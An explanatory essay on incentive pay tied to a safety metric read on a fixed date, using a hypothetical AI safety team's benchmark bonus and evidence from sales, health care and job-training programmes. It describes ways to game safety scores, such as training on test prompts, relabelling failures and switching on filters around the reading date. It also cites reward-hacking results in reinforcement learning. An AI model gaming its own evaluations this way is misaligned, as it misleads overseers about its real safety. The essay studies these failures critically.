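# Paying on a safety metric read at a fixed date: how the number gets gamed or timed, and what that means for AI companies

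## What can go wrong when pay depends on a number read on one day?

Employers often tie part of people's pay to a figure, such as a year's profit or the number of injuries in a factory, and buyers sometimes pay suppliers this way too. When the figure concerns safety and someone reads it on a date fixed in advance, people can earn the money either by making the workplace or product safer or by making the number look good on that day. Most of the evidence on which of these they do comes from sales pay, workplace safety, health care, banking and bonds. There is little direct evidence from AI companies, so most conclusions about them are inferences from other industries.

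In a hypothetical case, an AI company promises its safety team 100,000 dollars, to share, if its model scores at least 90 on a safety test on 31 December. The test has 1,000 prompts written to draw out harmful answers, and the score is the percentage that the model handles safely. In early December the model handles 870 safely, a score of 87, so the team has less than four weeks to get rid of 30 failures.

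It can make the model safer. Perhaps many of the failures come from a single trick, such as asking for the harmful material inside a piece of fiction, and the engineers retrain the model to refuse those requests. Failures drop from 130 to 95, the score rises to 90.5, and the model also refuses a customer who tries the trick in January.

The team can also raise the score by rescheduling work around the reading date. Suppose a repair planned for February would add three points, and a web-browsing feature due on 20 December would subtract four. The team finishes the repair before 31 December and delays the feature until 5 January. The score is 90 on 31 December and 86 a week later, the same as it would have been in February on the original schedule.

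The team can also train towards the test by training the model on the 1,000 prompts, or close copies of them, together with the right answers. The score might reach 97 while the model fails as often as before on prompts it has not seen. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that training a model already consists of adjusting it until some chosen measure improves, so the team's usual tools would be well suited to raising the score.

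The easiest method is to change what counts as a failure. If the team relabels 30 of the 130 failures as "borderline", the score rises to 90 per cent. Removing 34 failed prompts from the test as badly worded has the same effect, because 870 out of 966 is just over 90 per cent.

The company meant to pay only for a safer model. Moving the repair earlier helps a little, because customers get it some weeks sooner, unless the rush makes the repair worse. Training on the test prompts may help the model resist similar attacks, but the company can then no longer use the test to tell how safe its model is. Relabelling can be honest work, because graders do make mistakes, but the team has a reason to look for those mistakes only among the 130 failures, not the 870 passes.

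### The vocabulary

A safety metric is a number meant to stand for how safe a system, product or workplace is, such as the team's score or an injury rate. AI researchers often use the attack success rate, the share of a set of adversarial prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse. For the team's model in early December, it is 13 per cent. The reading date is the day on which someone reads the metric for pay or a contract, whereas the measurement window is the period whose events count towards that reading. The team's test has a window of one day. A factory's injury rate may have the same reading date but a window of twelve months, which leaves less room for a last-minute effort. The cutoff still matters, though, because an accident on 1 January counts towards next year's figure.

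The payout rule is the formula that turns the reading into money or a contractual right. The team's bonus is a cliff payout: a fixed sum at or above the target and nothing below it. With *s* for the score and *B* for the bonus in dollars,

*B*(*s*) = 100,000 if *s* ≥ 90, and 0 if *s* < 90.

A linear payout pays the same amount for each extra unit of the metric, for instance

*B*(*s*) = 1,000 × *s*.

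Going from 87 to 90 would earn the team 3,000 dollars under this linear rule and 100,000 under the cliff. The difference is largest for the last prompt, which lifts the count from 899 to 900 and is worth 100 dollars under the linear rule but the entire bonus under the cliff. Economists have formal models of how such a difference affects behaviour.

Timing means moving work, events or disclosures across the reading date without changing their total. Gaming means anything that raises the metric without raising safety, including timing, reclassification and failure to report. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, also counts neglecting work that no target covers as gaming.

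Real improvement and gaming are much harder for a board to tell apart in practice than in theory. Bevan and Hood list four situations that look identical to someone at the centre who sees only that the targets were met. Performance may be good throughout. The measured work may be good at the expense of the unmeasured work. The numbers may be accurate while the actions behind them defeat the purpose of the target. Or someone may have missed the target and doctored the data. A board that receives only a score of 90 on 31 December can't tell which of these happened.

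### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" in *Goodhart's law* (2018), and said it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The law has a good record as a warning, but it is not a theorem and doesn't predict how fast or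 how far a particular metric will fail.

At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a harsher version of Goodhart's remark through the evaluation of social programmes. He argued that the more weight decision-makers put on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Unlike Goodhart's remark, this covers damage to the work as well as to the number. One of his examples resembles the 31 December bonus. In Texarkana, in the United States, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, for a fee that depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They defended themselves by pointing out that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test.

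The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the wording most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about examinations, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the spread of auditing in British universities. The more universities expect everyone to get an upper-second-class degree, the less the degree separates one student from another.

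*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can diverge from its goal, and only one, the adversarial kind, involves somebody gaming the number. First among the other three, a high score may be partly due to luck or error. Second, the link between metric and goal may hold in the ordinary range but fail at the extreme. For example, a model that refuses every request would score 100 on the team's test but be useless. Third, the metric and the goal may have moved together only because something else affected both, so raising the metric does not advance the goal. An honest safety team could collect its 100,000 dollars in any of these three ways.

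### What the date adds

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern all describe metrics that people use for control, but they don't assume the metric is read on a particular day. When the date is fixed, the number only has to be good on that day. The team could switch on a very strict filter on 30 December that blocks most attacks but also many innocent medical questions, then switch it off on 2 January before complaints build up. Nobody would run the product that way for a year, but it is bearable for three days.

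From 2001 the government gave each English health care organisation an annual star rating based on about 50 targets, and managers' jobs and reputations depended on the result. One target concerned how many patients spent less than four hours in the emergency department. According to British Medical Association surveys cited by Bevan and Hood, hospitals widely drafted in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the period when the government measured them. Emergency patients may well have moved through faster in those weeks, but the patients whose operations were cancelled were worse off, and the figures did not show how hospitals performed in an ordinary week.

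Even an honest reading goes out of date, and in AI this can happen fast, so a reading from one day may not represent the year that a bonus covers. Developers adjust their models, the surrounding software changes, and users find new uses for both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a correct audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

Harm that appears after the measurement date also doesn't reduce anyone's pay, unless the contract provides otherwise. If the team's model passes on 31 December and helps a fraudster empty someone's savings in March, the team has already been paid, and the next reading will be of a newer model. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, observes that some parts of any real goal become visible only in the long term, and that competition for the proxy tends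 to push aside whatever is hard to quantify. Bevan and Hood describe a major English hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Incident forms later showed that 25 patients had lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

### Why safety figures are easy to distort

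Unlike a sales figure, a safety figure can seldom measure its target directly, because serious harm is rare. Suppose one company has a serious incident on average once every ten years and another has one every five. If incidents strike independently, the first has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record in any given year, and the second about 82 per cent. A bonus for a clean year would pay out at both companies most of the time, although the second is twice as dangerous. Bevan and Hood describe a milder version of this problem in surgery, where about 2 per cent of patients die and a single extra death sharply changes a surgeon's figure for the year. A surgeon who performs 100 operations a year with a true death rate of 2 per cent would record three or more deaths in roughly one year out of three, by chance alone.

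People who design safety pay look for frequent events to count, such as minor injuries, near misses or failed test prompts, but these are all proxies for safety. Even a count of incidents is a proxy, because it includes only those that somebody noticed and wrote down. Thomas and Uminsky describe the same problem in medicine, where researchers trying to predict strokes from health records found that accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the best predictors. The data recorded who had gone to a doctor, been tested and had the billing code for stroke added to their file, rather than who had actually had a stroke, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

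Braganza pictures the quality of a proxy as the angle between work on the proxy and work on the goal. The cosine of the angle is the share of effort aimed only at the proxy that still benefits the goal. At 0 degrees the two kinds of work are the same. At 60 degrees half the effort carries over, at 90 degrees none does, and beyond 90 degrees improving the proxy harms the goal. The angle is part of his model, and nobody can measure it from a real safety test, but it helps identify the right question to ask about the 31 December bonus, which is how much safety the company would get if the team cared only about the score.

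Scores on AI safety tests may be a poor guide to actual safety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Of these, 81 per cent test only for known risks defined in advance, 89 per cent run on fixed data, and 79 per cent reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between degrees of harm. On a test like the team's, a crude joke and usable instructions for a weapon would each lower the score by a tenth of a point. Yu and colleagues call the result a "proxy-of-a-proxy", since designers first turn safety into a set of prompts, then turn the model's answers into a score.

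The score also doesn't reflect how often each kind of request comes up in real use. Yu and colleagues estimated exposure for one older model, Claude 3 Haiku, by multiplying the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The model refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity, but the estimated exposure per real query was about six times higher for hate and toxicity. These weaknesses in the tests are documented in AI, but the claim that staff would exploit them for a bonus is an inference from other industries.

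Another weakness is that the people who stand to gain from a safety figure often produce it. They run the test, decide which reports count as incidents and fill in the forms. In the English health service, much of the data came from the same organisations that the government was rating, and Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of it. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments, but in a survey of patients only 77 per cent said they had. Poor record-keeping may account for part of that gap, since auditors found hospitals using computer systems that were older than the targets, but the lack of a systematic audit makes it harder to say how much.

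The body that sets the target may not be eager to check for manipulation either. Goodhart noted that authorities that have announced a target often want to show they have met it, and may ignore manipulation they suspect. A board that has told investors about its safety bonus has the same interest as the team in a score of 90.

Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December 2026. An outside auditor would make it harder for a team to relabel its own failures, but would do much less to stop a company from timing its results to the audit if the company still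 chose the date.

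## Why do the deadline and the shape of the payout change behaviour?

The safety team in the hypothetical case earns 100,000 dollars if its model scores at least 90 on 31 December. The example has so far treated the score as exact, but two runs of a test on the same model can give different scores, because the model words its answers differently and graders disagree about borderline ones. For a model with a true score of 90, drawing 1,000 new prompts at random for each run would by itself give the score a standard deviation of nearly one point. Suppose that these sources together add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points.

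Let *m* be the score the team should expect. It wins the bonus with probability Φ((*m* − 90)/2), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The expected bonus is 100,000 times that probability, and its slope is the value of a slightly better model, in dollars per point:

100,000 × φ((*m* − 90)/2) / 2, where φ(*z*) = e^(−*z*²/2) / √(2π).

At an expected score of 90, which is the target, φ(0) is 0.399, so one more point is worth about $19,900. At 84 or 96, three standard deviations from the target, φ(3) is 0.0044 and one more point is worth about $220.

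| Expected score | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus (dollars) | One more point under the cliff (dollars) | One more point under the linear rule (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.1% | 135 | 220 | 1,000 |
| 87 | 6.7% | 6,700 | 6,500 | 1,000 |
| 90 | 50% | 50,000 | 19,900 | 1,000 |
| 93 | 93.3% | 93,300 | 6,500 | 1,000 |
| 96 | 99.9% | 99,900 | 220 | 1,000 |

The deadline limits how much the team can still raise its score. Suppose it has time to gain two points before 31 December. Going from 89 to 91 adds 38,300 dollars to the expected bonus, so the team will work through the holidays. Going from 84 to 86 adds only 2,100 dollars, as does going from 94 to 96, so a team starting at either score has little reason to keep pushing. With a whole year left, the team at 84 might still think it worth trying, since reaching 93 would be worth about 93,000 dollars. *Contracting with Moral Hazard*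 (Georgiadis, 2022), a review of the economics of incentive pay, describes the same logic for a salesperson with a quarterly quota, who has no reason to keep working after meeting it and gives up if it looks out of reach.

A cliff also changes how much risk people want to take. Suppose a late change to the model would leave a team's expected score at 84 but raise the standard deviation from 2 points to 6, because nobody knows how well the change will work. The team's chance of the bonus would rise from about 0.1 per cent to 16 per cent, which gives it a reason to make the change. A team expecting 96 would turn down an equally uncertain change even if it raised the expected score to 98, because its chance of the bonus would fall from 99.9 per cent to 91 per cent.

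More accurate measurement doesn't solve this, because it makes the cliff steeper. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point, an extra point is worth 39,900 dollars at 90 but only 440 dollars at 87.

### Borrowing from next year

The shape of the payout also determines what people gain by moving work across the reading date. Suppose the company pays the team *b* dollars for each point it adds to the score in a calendar year, and the rate is the same every year. If the team brings a one-point improvement forward from January to December, it earns *b* this year and gives up *b* next year. Its only gain is getting the money a year sooner, which is worth about 48 dollars if *b* is 1,000 dollars and interest is 5 per cent.

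Now suppose the company instead pays 100,000 dollars for each year in which the team adds at least five points. The team is on course to add four this year and seven next year. If it brings one point forward, it adds five this year and six next year, and collects two bonuses instead of one for the same total improvement. A team can also gain by delaying. If it is on course for two points this year and four next year, it has no chance of this year's bonus, so it holds back one point until January and wins next year's.

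The linear rule removes most of the reason to borrow only if the people who gain from borrowing also bear the later loss. An engineer who leaves in January keeps the *b* dollars she gained in December, and whoever takes over her target bears the loss. A supplier whose contract is about to end has the same incentive to borrow, as does anyone who expects a lower rate next year.

It also matters whether the company pays for what happens during the year or for the level on its last day. The original 31 December bonus depends on the level. If the team finishes the repair planned for February in December instead, this year's score rises by three points and next year's doesn't change, because the repair would have been in place by then anyway. Even the linear rule pays the team an extra 3,000 dollars for finishing early, without reducing next year's bonus. That is still a much smaller temptation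 than the 100,000-dollar cliff.

### The case for linear pay

In the simplest standard model of incentives, where an employee chooses once how hard to work and the result depends on that effort plus luck, a suitable cliff can work better than any linear contract. James Mirrlees showed this in the 1970s, as Gibbons (2001) recounts in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. The company sets a low target and a harsh penalty for missing it. If luck follows a normal distribution, a very bad result is strong evidence of slacking, so someone who works hard will almost never incur the penalty and bears hardly any risk.

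In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) calls Mirrlees's example "extremely unrealistic". The cliff works in that example because the employee learns nothing along the way, whereas a real salesperson with a monthly target can watch her running total. If she is far short near the end of the month, or has already reached the target, she may push sales into the next month to get a head start on the next bonus.

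Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, modelled an employee who can adjust her effort as results come in. In a simple version, she makes either one sale or none in each period, and sees all her past sales before deciding how hard to work next. The best contract pays the same base and the same bonus per sale in every period. Her total pay therefore rises in a straight line with total sales, regardless of when she made them, and she works equally hard throughout. They found the same in continuous time, where she controls the average rate at which results grow and small random shocks move them up or down. Part of their explanation is that an employee with many options can exploit a complicated non-linear rule.

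The result makes the strong assumptions that the employee's dislike of a given gamble doesn't change as she gets richer, and that what she does on one day affects only that day's outcome. Safety work often breaks the second assumption, since a team that rushes a repair in December may cause failures in March. Serious incidents are also rare and large, unlike the small, frequent shocks in the continuous version.

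Under other assumptions, the best contract can again have a cliff. Georgiadis describes a model by Palomino and Prat in which the employee chooses both the average and the riskiness of the results, and the best contract is a bonus with only two possible payments. But he also reports Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result that a company should pay linearly if it knows only some of the actions open to an employee and wants the highest profit it can guarantee itself. An AI company is probably closer to Carroll's case, because it can't list in advance all the ways to raise a safety score.

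Even with linear pay, the company has to choose a rate. Suppose the measured result is effort *e* plus noise, each unit of it is worth one dollar to the company, and effort costs the employee ½*ce*². She works until another unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which happens at *e* = *b*/*c*. The gamble in her pay costs her the equivalent of ½*rb*²σ². Subtracting both costs from the value of her effort, and choosing *b* to make what remains as large as possible, gives

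*b*\* = 1 / (1 + *r c* σ²).

Here *b*\* is the best rate, as a share of what each unit is worth to the company, *r* is the employee's aversion to risk, *c* is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If *r c* σ² equals 1, the company should pay the employee half of what each unit is worth. If the standard deviation of the noise then doubles, σ² becomes four times as large and the best rate falls to a fifth of that value. A yearly count of serious incidents is mostly noise, so by this formula the rate paid on it should be low.

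But the formula gives a rate of exactly zero only if the noise or the aversion to risk is infinite, so it can't explain why most employees receive fixed pay.

### Two tasks, one of them measured

Suppose the safety team both fixes the kinds of failure that the test detects and looks for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The score reflects only the first job. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) found in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that the best bonus for this kind of work can be no bonus, even when the measured job can be measured perfectly and the employee doesn't mind risk.

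The proof assumes that people can divide their attention between the two jobs as they like, and that an hour on one is as tiring as an hour on the other. It also assumes that they will happily do some work for a fixed wage, say 40 hours a week, because they don't dislike all work. Finally, it assumes that the unmeasured job is essential, so if nobody does it, the whole effort is worth nothing to the company.

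With a fixed wage, the team doesn't care how it splits the 40 hours and will follow whatever split the company asks for. If the company adds a bonus of one dollar per point, an hour on the measured job earns a little and an hour on the other earns nothing, so the team spends all its time on the measured job and the value to the company drops to zero. A larger bonus gets the team to work more hours, but still only on the measured job. A penalty for a high score is no better, because the team would stop doing the measured job.

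Real people are less extreme, since many safety engineers care about unknown dangers whatever their bonus depends on. When the two jobs compete only partly, Holmström and Milgrom's formula subtracts the value of the displaced work. Suppose an hour on the measured job is worth 100 dollars to the company but displaces half an hour of searching, which is worth 150 dollars an hour. The measured hour then adds only 25 dollars, and the company should set its rate based on that value. If searching is worth more than 200 dollars an hour, the company should pay nothing for the score. If the jobs help each other, for instance because fixing known failures often turns up new ones, the formula adds value instead of subtracting it.

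Flat pay is therefore best when the unmeasured work is essential, competes closely with the measured work for people's time, and gets done to some extent without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom use the model to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and very disruptive. A homeowner can check the completion date but not the quality of the work behind the walls, so a builder rushing to earn the bonus would do that work less carefully. Contracts for commercial buildings often do reward punctuality, and Holmström and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality.

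They also say the model suits pay over "a month, a quarter, or perhaps a year". Much of the harm from a neglected danger could appear later than that.

### Whether the bonus buys the right work

A team may also raise the score through work that has no value to the company, such as training on the test prompts. The economist George Baker analysed this kind of distortion in 1992 and in later work. In Gibbons's version of the model, the employee can do two things, in amounts *a*₁ and *a*₂. Their value to the company is *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, and they raise the metric by *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. Each gets harder the more of it she does, at a cost of half its square. If the company pays *b* per unit of the metric, she chooses *a*₁ = *bg*₁ and *a*₂ = *bg*₂, and the best rate is

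*b*\* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂²) = (|*f*| / |*g*|) cos θ.

The bars denote the length of each list of effects, treated as an arrow, and θ is the angle between the two arrows. Braganza uses an angle in the same way to picture proxy and goal, but here the angle helps to set a rate of pay.

Suppose repairing the model and training on the test prompts raise the score equally, but only repairs are worth anything. Then *f* is (1, 0), *g* is (1, 1), and the best rate is one half. If the company paid the full value of 1, the cost of training on the prompts would cancel the entire net benefit of the repairs. If that training raises the score three times as fast as repairs do, the best rate falls to one tenth. If each unit of training also does a third as much harm as a unit of repair does good, the best rate is zero.

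The past correlation between a score and real safety is a poor guide to how a bonus will change behaviour. Gibbons gives the example of a division's earnings and the company's share price. They may be closely correlated because both rise and fall with the economy, but a manager who earns a bonus for this year's profit still has reason to neglect the longer term. In a hypothetical AI case, scores and real safety might have improved together over five generations of models because each generation was better at understanding requests. A December bonus would lead staff to spend four weeks on whatever raises the score fastest, since they couldn't build a new generation of model in that time. Whether the score is a good basis for pay depends on whether that work also makes the model safer. By the same reasoning, a noisy metric with a weak past correlation can be a good basis for pay if the only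 practical way to raise it is to make the model safer.

The calculation leaves out risk aversion and assumes that the two activities don't compete for the employee's time. A bigger practical problem is that the company has to know how much each activity moves the score. The team usually knows more about this than the board, and may discover new ways to raise the score only after the bonus is in place.

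### When a good result raises the next target

Companies often base next year's target on this year's result. If a good result leads to a harder target, people have a reason to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied it in a two-period model. The employee knows her own ability better than the company does, and the company revises her contract after seeing how she performed in the first period. A strong first result suggests she could do well under tougher terms.

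Suppose the safety team could reach 94 this December, and the company sets each year's target one point above the last score. A score of 94 earns the same $100,000 as a score of 90, but next year's target would be 95 instead of 91. The team is better off stopping slightly above 90, to allow for noise, and holding its finished repairs until January. Customers then use a less safe model for several weeks even though the fixes exist. If the team expects to miss the target anyway, it has a reason to miss by a wide margin, because a lower score also lowers next year's target.

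A ratchet can also lead people to manipulate this year's figure. Gibbons describes how H.J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing the dates of shipments and paying early for services they hadn't yet received.

The ratchet depends on the company being free to revise the terms and on the employee staying to face them. If the company fixes its targets for several years and keeps its word, a good result now doesn't make the team's later targets harder. An engineer who is about to leave has no reason to hold back results in her last December, because next year's target won't apply to her. She also has an incentive to bring results forward from next year, since she won't be there when next year's number suffers.

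### Pushing a metric to its extreme

Selecting hard for a high score can do harm even when nobody tries to game it. Suppose the team trains 200 versions of its model and submits the one with the highest score. That version probably came first partly because it is safer and partly because of error in the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the true goal and ξ is the error, and work out how ξ affects the correlation between *M* and *G* among the candidates with the highest *M*. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero, so pushing the metric further is useless. In the strong form, it becomes negative, so pushing further does harm.

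How much selection a metric can withstand before it stops being informative depends on how often very large gaps between the metric and the goal occur. If the goal and the gap both follow normal distributions, large gaps are extremely rare and the metric remains informative even under strong selection. For example, if the overall correlation between metric and goal is 0.99, then by an approximate condition, the correlation among the top candidates would remain useful until someone picked out about the best one in 50 billion.

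When the gaps between the metric and the goal are heavy-tailed, however, enormous gaps turn up now and then. Under a power law, for example, a gap ten times as large is less common only by a fixed factor. If the goal can vary only within limits, the candidates with the highest scores are mostly those with enormous gaps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with a correlation of 0.99 between metric and goal, it may be counterproductive to keep fewer than the top 14 per cent. Safely keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Choosing the best of 200 versions is stricter still, since it keeps only the top 0.5 per cent.

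In these cases, harder selection first raises the true goal, then lowers it until the chosen candidates are no better than average. The goal can fall below average only if the gap depends on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the gap has the heaviest tails for the worst candidates, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets harder. An AI safety test could have a mild version of this problem if the versions that had memorised the most answers were also the least safe. Heavy tails are harmless when the goal's own tail is heavier than the gap's, because the top candidates are then exceptional on the goal itself.

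These theorems concern selection from a fixed pool and don't model a team that changes its methods in response to a bonus. A score between 0 and 100 can't have an unlimited tail, so the extreme results don't strictly apply to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system, in which the metric underestimated how much users' tastes would follow what they had already seen. Although the correlation between the metric and the true goal was 0.8, the algorithm with the highest metric scored 986 on the goal, while the best of the 100,000 candidates scored 56,539.

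In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small simulated worlds where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. They gave the program an imperfect version of the true reward and made it optimise that version harder and harder. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

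## Do people paid on a deadline work harder, or only move the dates?

The theory of cliff payouts predicts that people close to a target will both work harder as the deadline approaches and pull results forward from the next period. Either response raises the number on the reading date, but only pulling results forward leaves a gap in the next period. Researchers have looked for that gap mainly in sales, where companies record the date and price of every deal.

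### Fiscal years that end in different months

Manufacturers sell more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the start, than in the middle. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found this pattern in addition to ordinary seasonal changes over the calendar year. He links it to the pay of salespeople and executives, which typically depends non-linearly on the year's revenue.

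The test is possible only because companies end their fiscal years in different months. One maker of machine tools might end its fiscal year in June and another in December. If customers buy in December because their own budgets are about to expire, both companies should have their best month in December. If pay drives the pattern, the first company should also do unusually well in June. American companies allow many such comparisons because their fiscal years differ widely even within one industry, according to *The Choice of Fiscal Year and the Earnings–Return Relationship* (2019).

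But companies don't choose their fiscal years at random. Many retailers end theirs in January, after the Christmas rush, and TiVo, which made digital video recorders, moved its year-end from December to January partly to fit the seasons in its business. A company that ends its year just after its busy season will show high sales at the end and low sales at the start even if nobody earns a bonus. Comparing companies in the same industry reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Company totals also can't show whether the extra sales came from harder work or from orders moved forward from the next year.

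### Software deals that wait for the right quarter

*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) examines individual deals at a leading vendor of enterprise software, the large systems that companies often take a year or more to buy. According to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014) by Kwak, who used to work in the industry, the data cover close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average price of about 350,000 dollars and an average discount of over 30 per cent.

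At this vendor, the commission rate rose with a salesperson's total sales for the quarter. Larkin's *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*, a companion paper apparently about the same vendor, gives a representative schedule. A salesperson earns 2 per cent, or 5,000 dollars, on a 250,000-dollar sale if it is her only one that quarter, but 24 per cent, or 60,000 dollars, if she has also sold more than 6 million dollars' worth of other software. She therefore wants to close her deals in the same quarter, and she can give customers a 20 per cent discount, without asking anyone, to get them to sign when it suits her. With that discount, the vendor receives only 200,000 dollars for the sale, but at the top rate she still earns 48,000 dollars.

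For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in the quarters when closing paid them more. He estimates that this cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of revenue, or roughly 23 to 31 million dollars a year using Kwak's averages.

A reader with 25 years in enterprise software replied to Kwak that the pressure comes mainly from managers, who want every possible deal closed by the end of the quarter and have to approve large discounts. Managers probably do add to the discounts, but pressure on the whole sales force wouldn't by itself explain why discounts followed each salesperson's commission. Kwak also notes that the scheme could still be worth its cost if it makes people work harder, and a figure for lost revenue doesn't show whether it does.

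Salespeople also move deals for rewards other than money. The vendor in the companion paper admits the top 10 per cent of each year's sellers to a "Sales Club", which brings a short trip, an email from the chief executive to all staff and a gold star on the business card. At the end of the third quarter, the company tells everyone the current cutoff. Some salespeople must then choose between closing a deal by December, which helps them get into the club, and holding it for a bigger commission in the new year. Larkin estimates from these choices that the average salesperson valued membership at about 27,000 dollars, although the trip cost the company at most 2,000. So a company that pays nothing for a safety score could still give its teams a strong reason to time their results if it publishes a ranking of them each December.

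Managers who set targets may have targets of their own. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used records from 244 companies to study sales managers who were close to their own quotas. These managers had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and to lower those salespeople's quotas. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13 to 15 per cent of the decisions to retain poor performers or adjust their quotas.

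### Recruiters and executives

In 1990 Beth Asch published a study of US Navy recruiters whose bonuses depended on recruitment quotas. She found that they manipulated the reporting of new recruits in response to the bonuses, as Courty and Marschke (2003) recount in *Making Government Accountable*.

Executives can move profit between years without changing what the company makes or sells, because accounting rules give them some choice about when to record income and costs. Suppose a manager's bonus starts at a profit of 10 million dollars and stops growing at 20 million. If she is heading for 23 million, the last 3 million earn her nothing this year, so she would rather record them next year. If she is heading for 9.5 million, she looks for half a million of next year's profit to record this year. If she is heading for 6 million, she has no bonus to lose, so she may record some of next year's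 costs early to make next year's target easier to reach.

In a 1985 study of executive bonus plans, Paul Healy found that managers whose pay depended on annual income thresholds used their discretion over the timing of income to smooth their own pay from year to year, according to Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) in *The Performance of Performance Standards*. He studied what managers reported and didn't examine whether the bonuses also made them more productive.

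An unusual fourth quarter in a company's accounts is weak evidence that managers are responding to a deadline unless it can be linked to a bonus plan. Binz finds in *The Fourth Quarter Earnings Effect* that companies' earnings are on average 47.4 per cent lower in the fourth fiscal quarter than in the other three. Managers trying to reach an annual profit target would tend to raise fourth-quarter earnings instead.

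### Training centres that chose the reading date

The most detailed evidence comes from government job training in the United States, where local centres had some choice over when each trainee's result was measured. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 centres trained poor people for work. The Department of Labor wanted to know how much the training raised people's earnings, but measuring that takes years and requires a comparison group. It used a simpler metric instead, the employment rate at termination. This was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their file, among all trainees whose files it closed during the fiscal year, from July to June.

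Centres that met their standards could win a larger budget. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) reports that in one year the average award was worth 7 per cent of a centre's budget and the largest 57 per cent. Many states, including Georgia, used a cliff payout, with the whole award paid for meeting the standards and nothing extra for exceeding them. Few centres seem to have passed the money on as staff bonuses. Managers apparently wanted the awards because they paid for more training, helped the managers' professional reputations and gave local politicians something to take credit for. In this respect the awards resemble a contract payment to a company more than a bonus to an employee.

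Under an earlier programme, centres had kept some unsuccessful trainees on their books for two or three years after the last contact. The department therefore made centres close a trainee's file within 90 days of her last training, but they could still choose the day. If she had a job on her last day of training, the centre did best to close her file at once, because about a quarter of those who had a job when they left the programme no longer held it three months later. If she had no job, the centre did best to wait and close the file on the day she found one, or on day 90 if she didn't.

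On average, centres followed this strategy. Courty and Marschke, in their chapter of the book by Heckman and colleagues, estimate that it raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 per cent. The jobs that trainees found during the wait were real, and a centre may have helped them look. But the strategy also let the centre record a success if a trainee was in work on any of 90 days, even if the job lasted only a week.

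Centres' behaviour at the end of the fiscal year is harder to defend than waiting until a trainee finds work, which could be good practice. By June, a typical centre had people who had recently finished training and were still unemployed, and it could close their files before or after the year ended. Suppose a centre's standard is 60 per cent, it has closed 200 files so far, and the files of 30 unemployed trainees are still open.

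If 150 of the 200 had jobs, the centre can close all 30 files in June, report 65 per cent and start the new year without them. If only 110 had jobs, it has already missed the standard, so it also closes all 30, because a worse result this year costs it nothing. In between, it has to ration them. With *E* for the number who had jobs, *N* for the number of files closed and *S* for the standard, the most it can close and still win the award is

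*E*/*S* − *N*.

If 130 had jobs, this comes to 130/0.6 − 200 = 16.7, so the centre closes 16 files in June and holds the other 14 until July.

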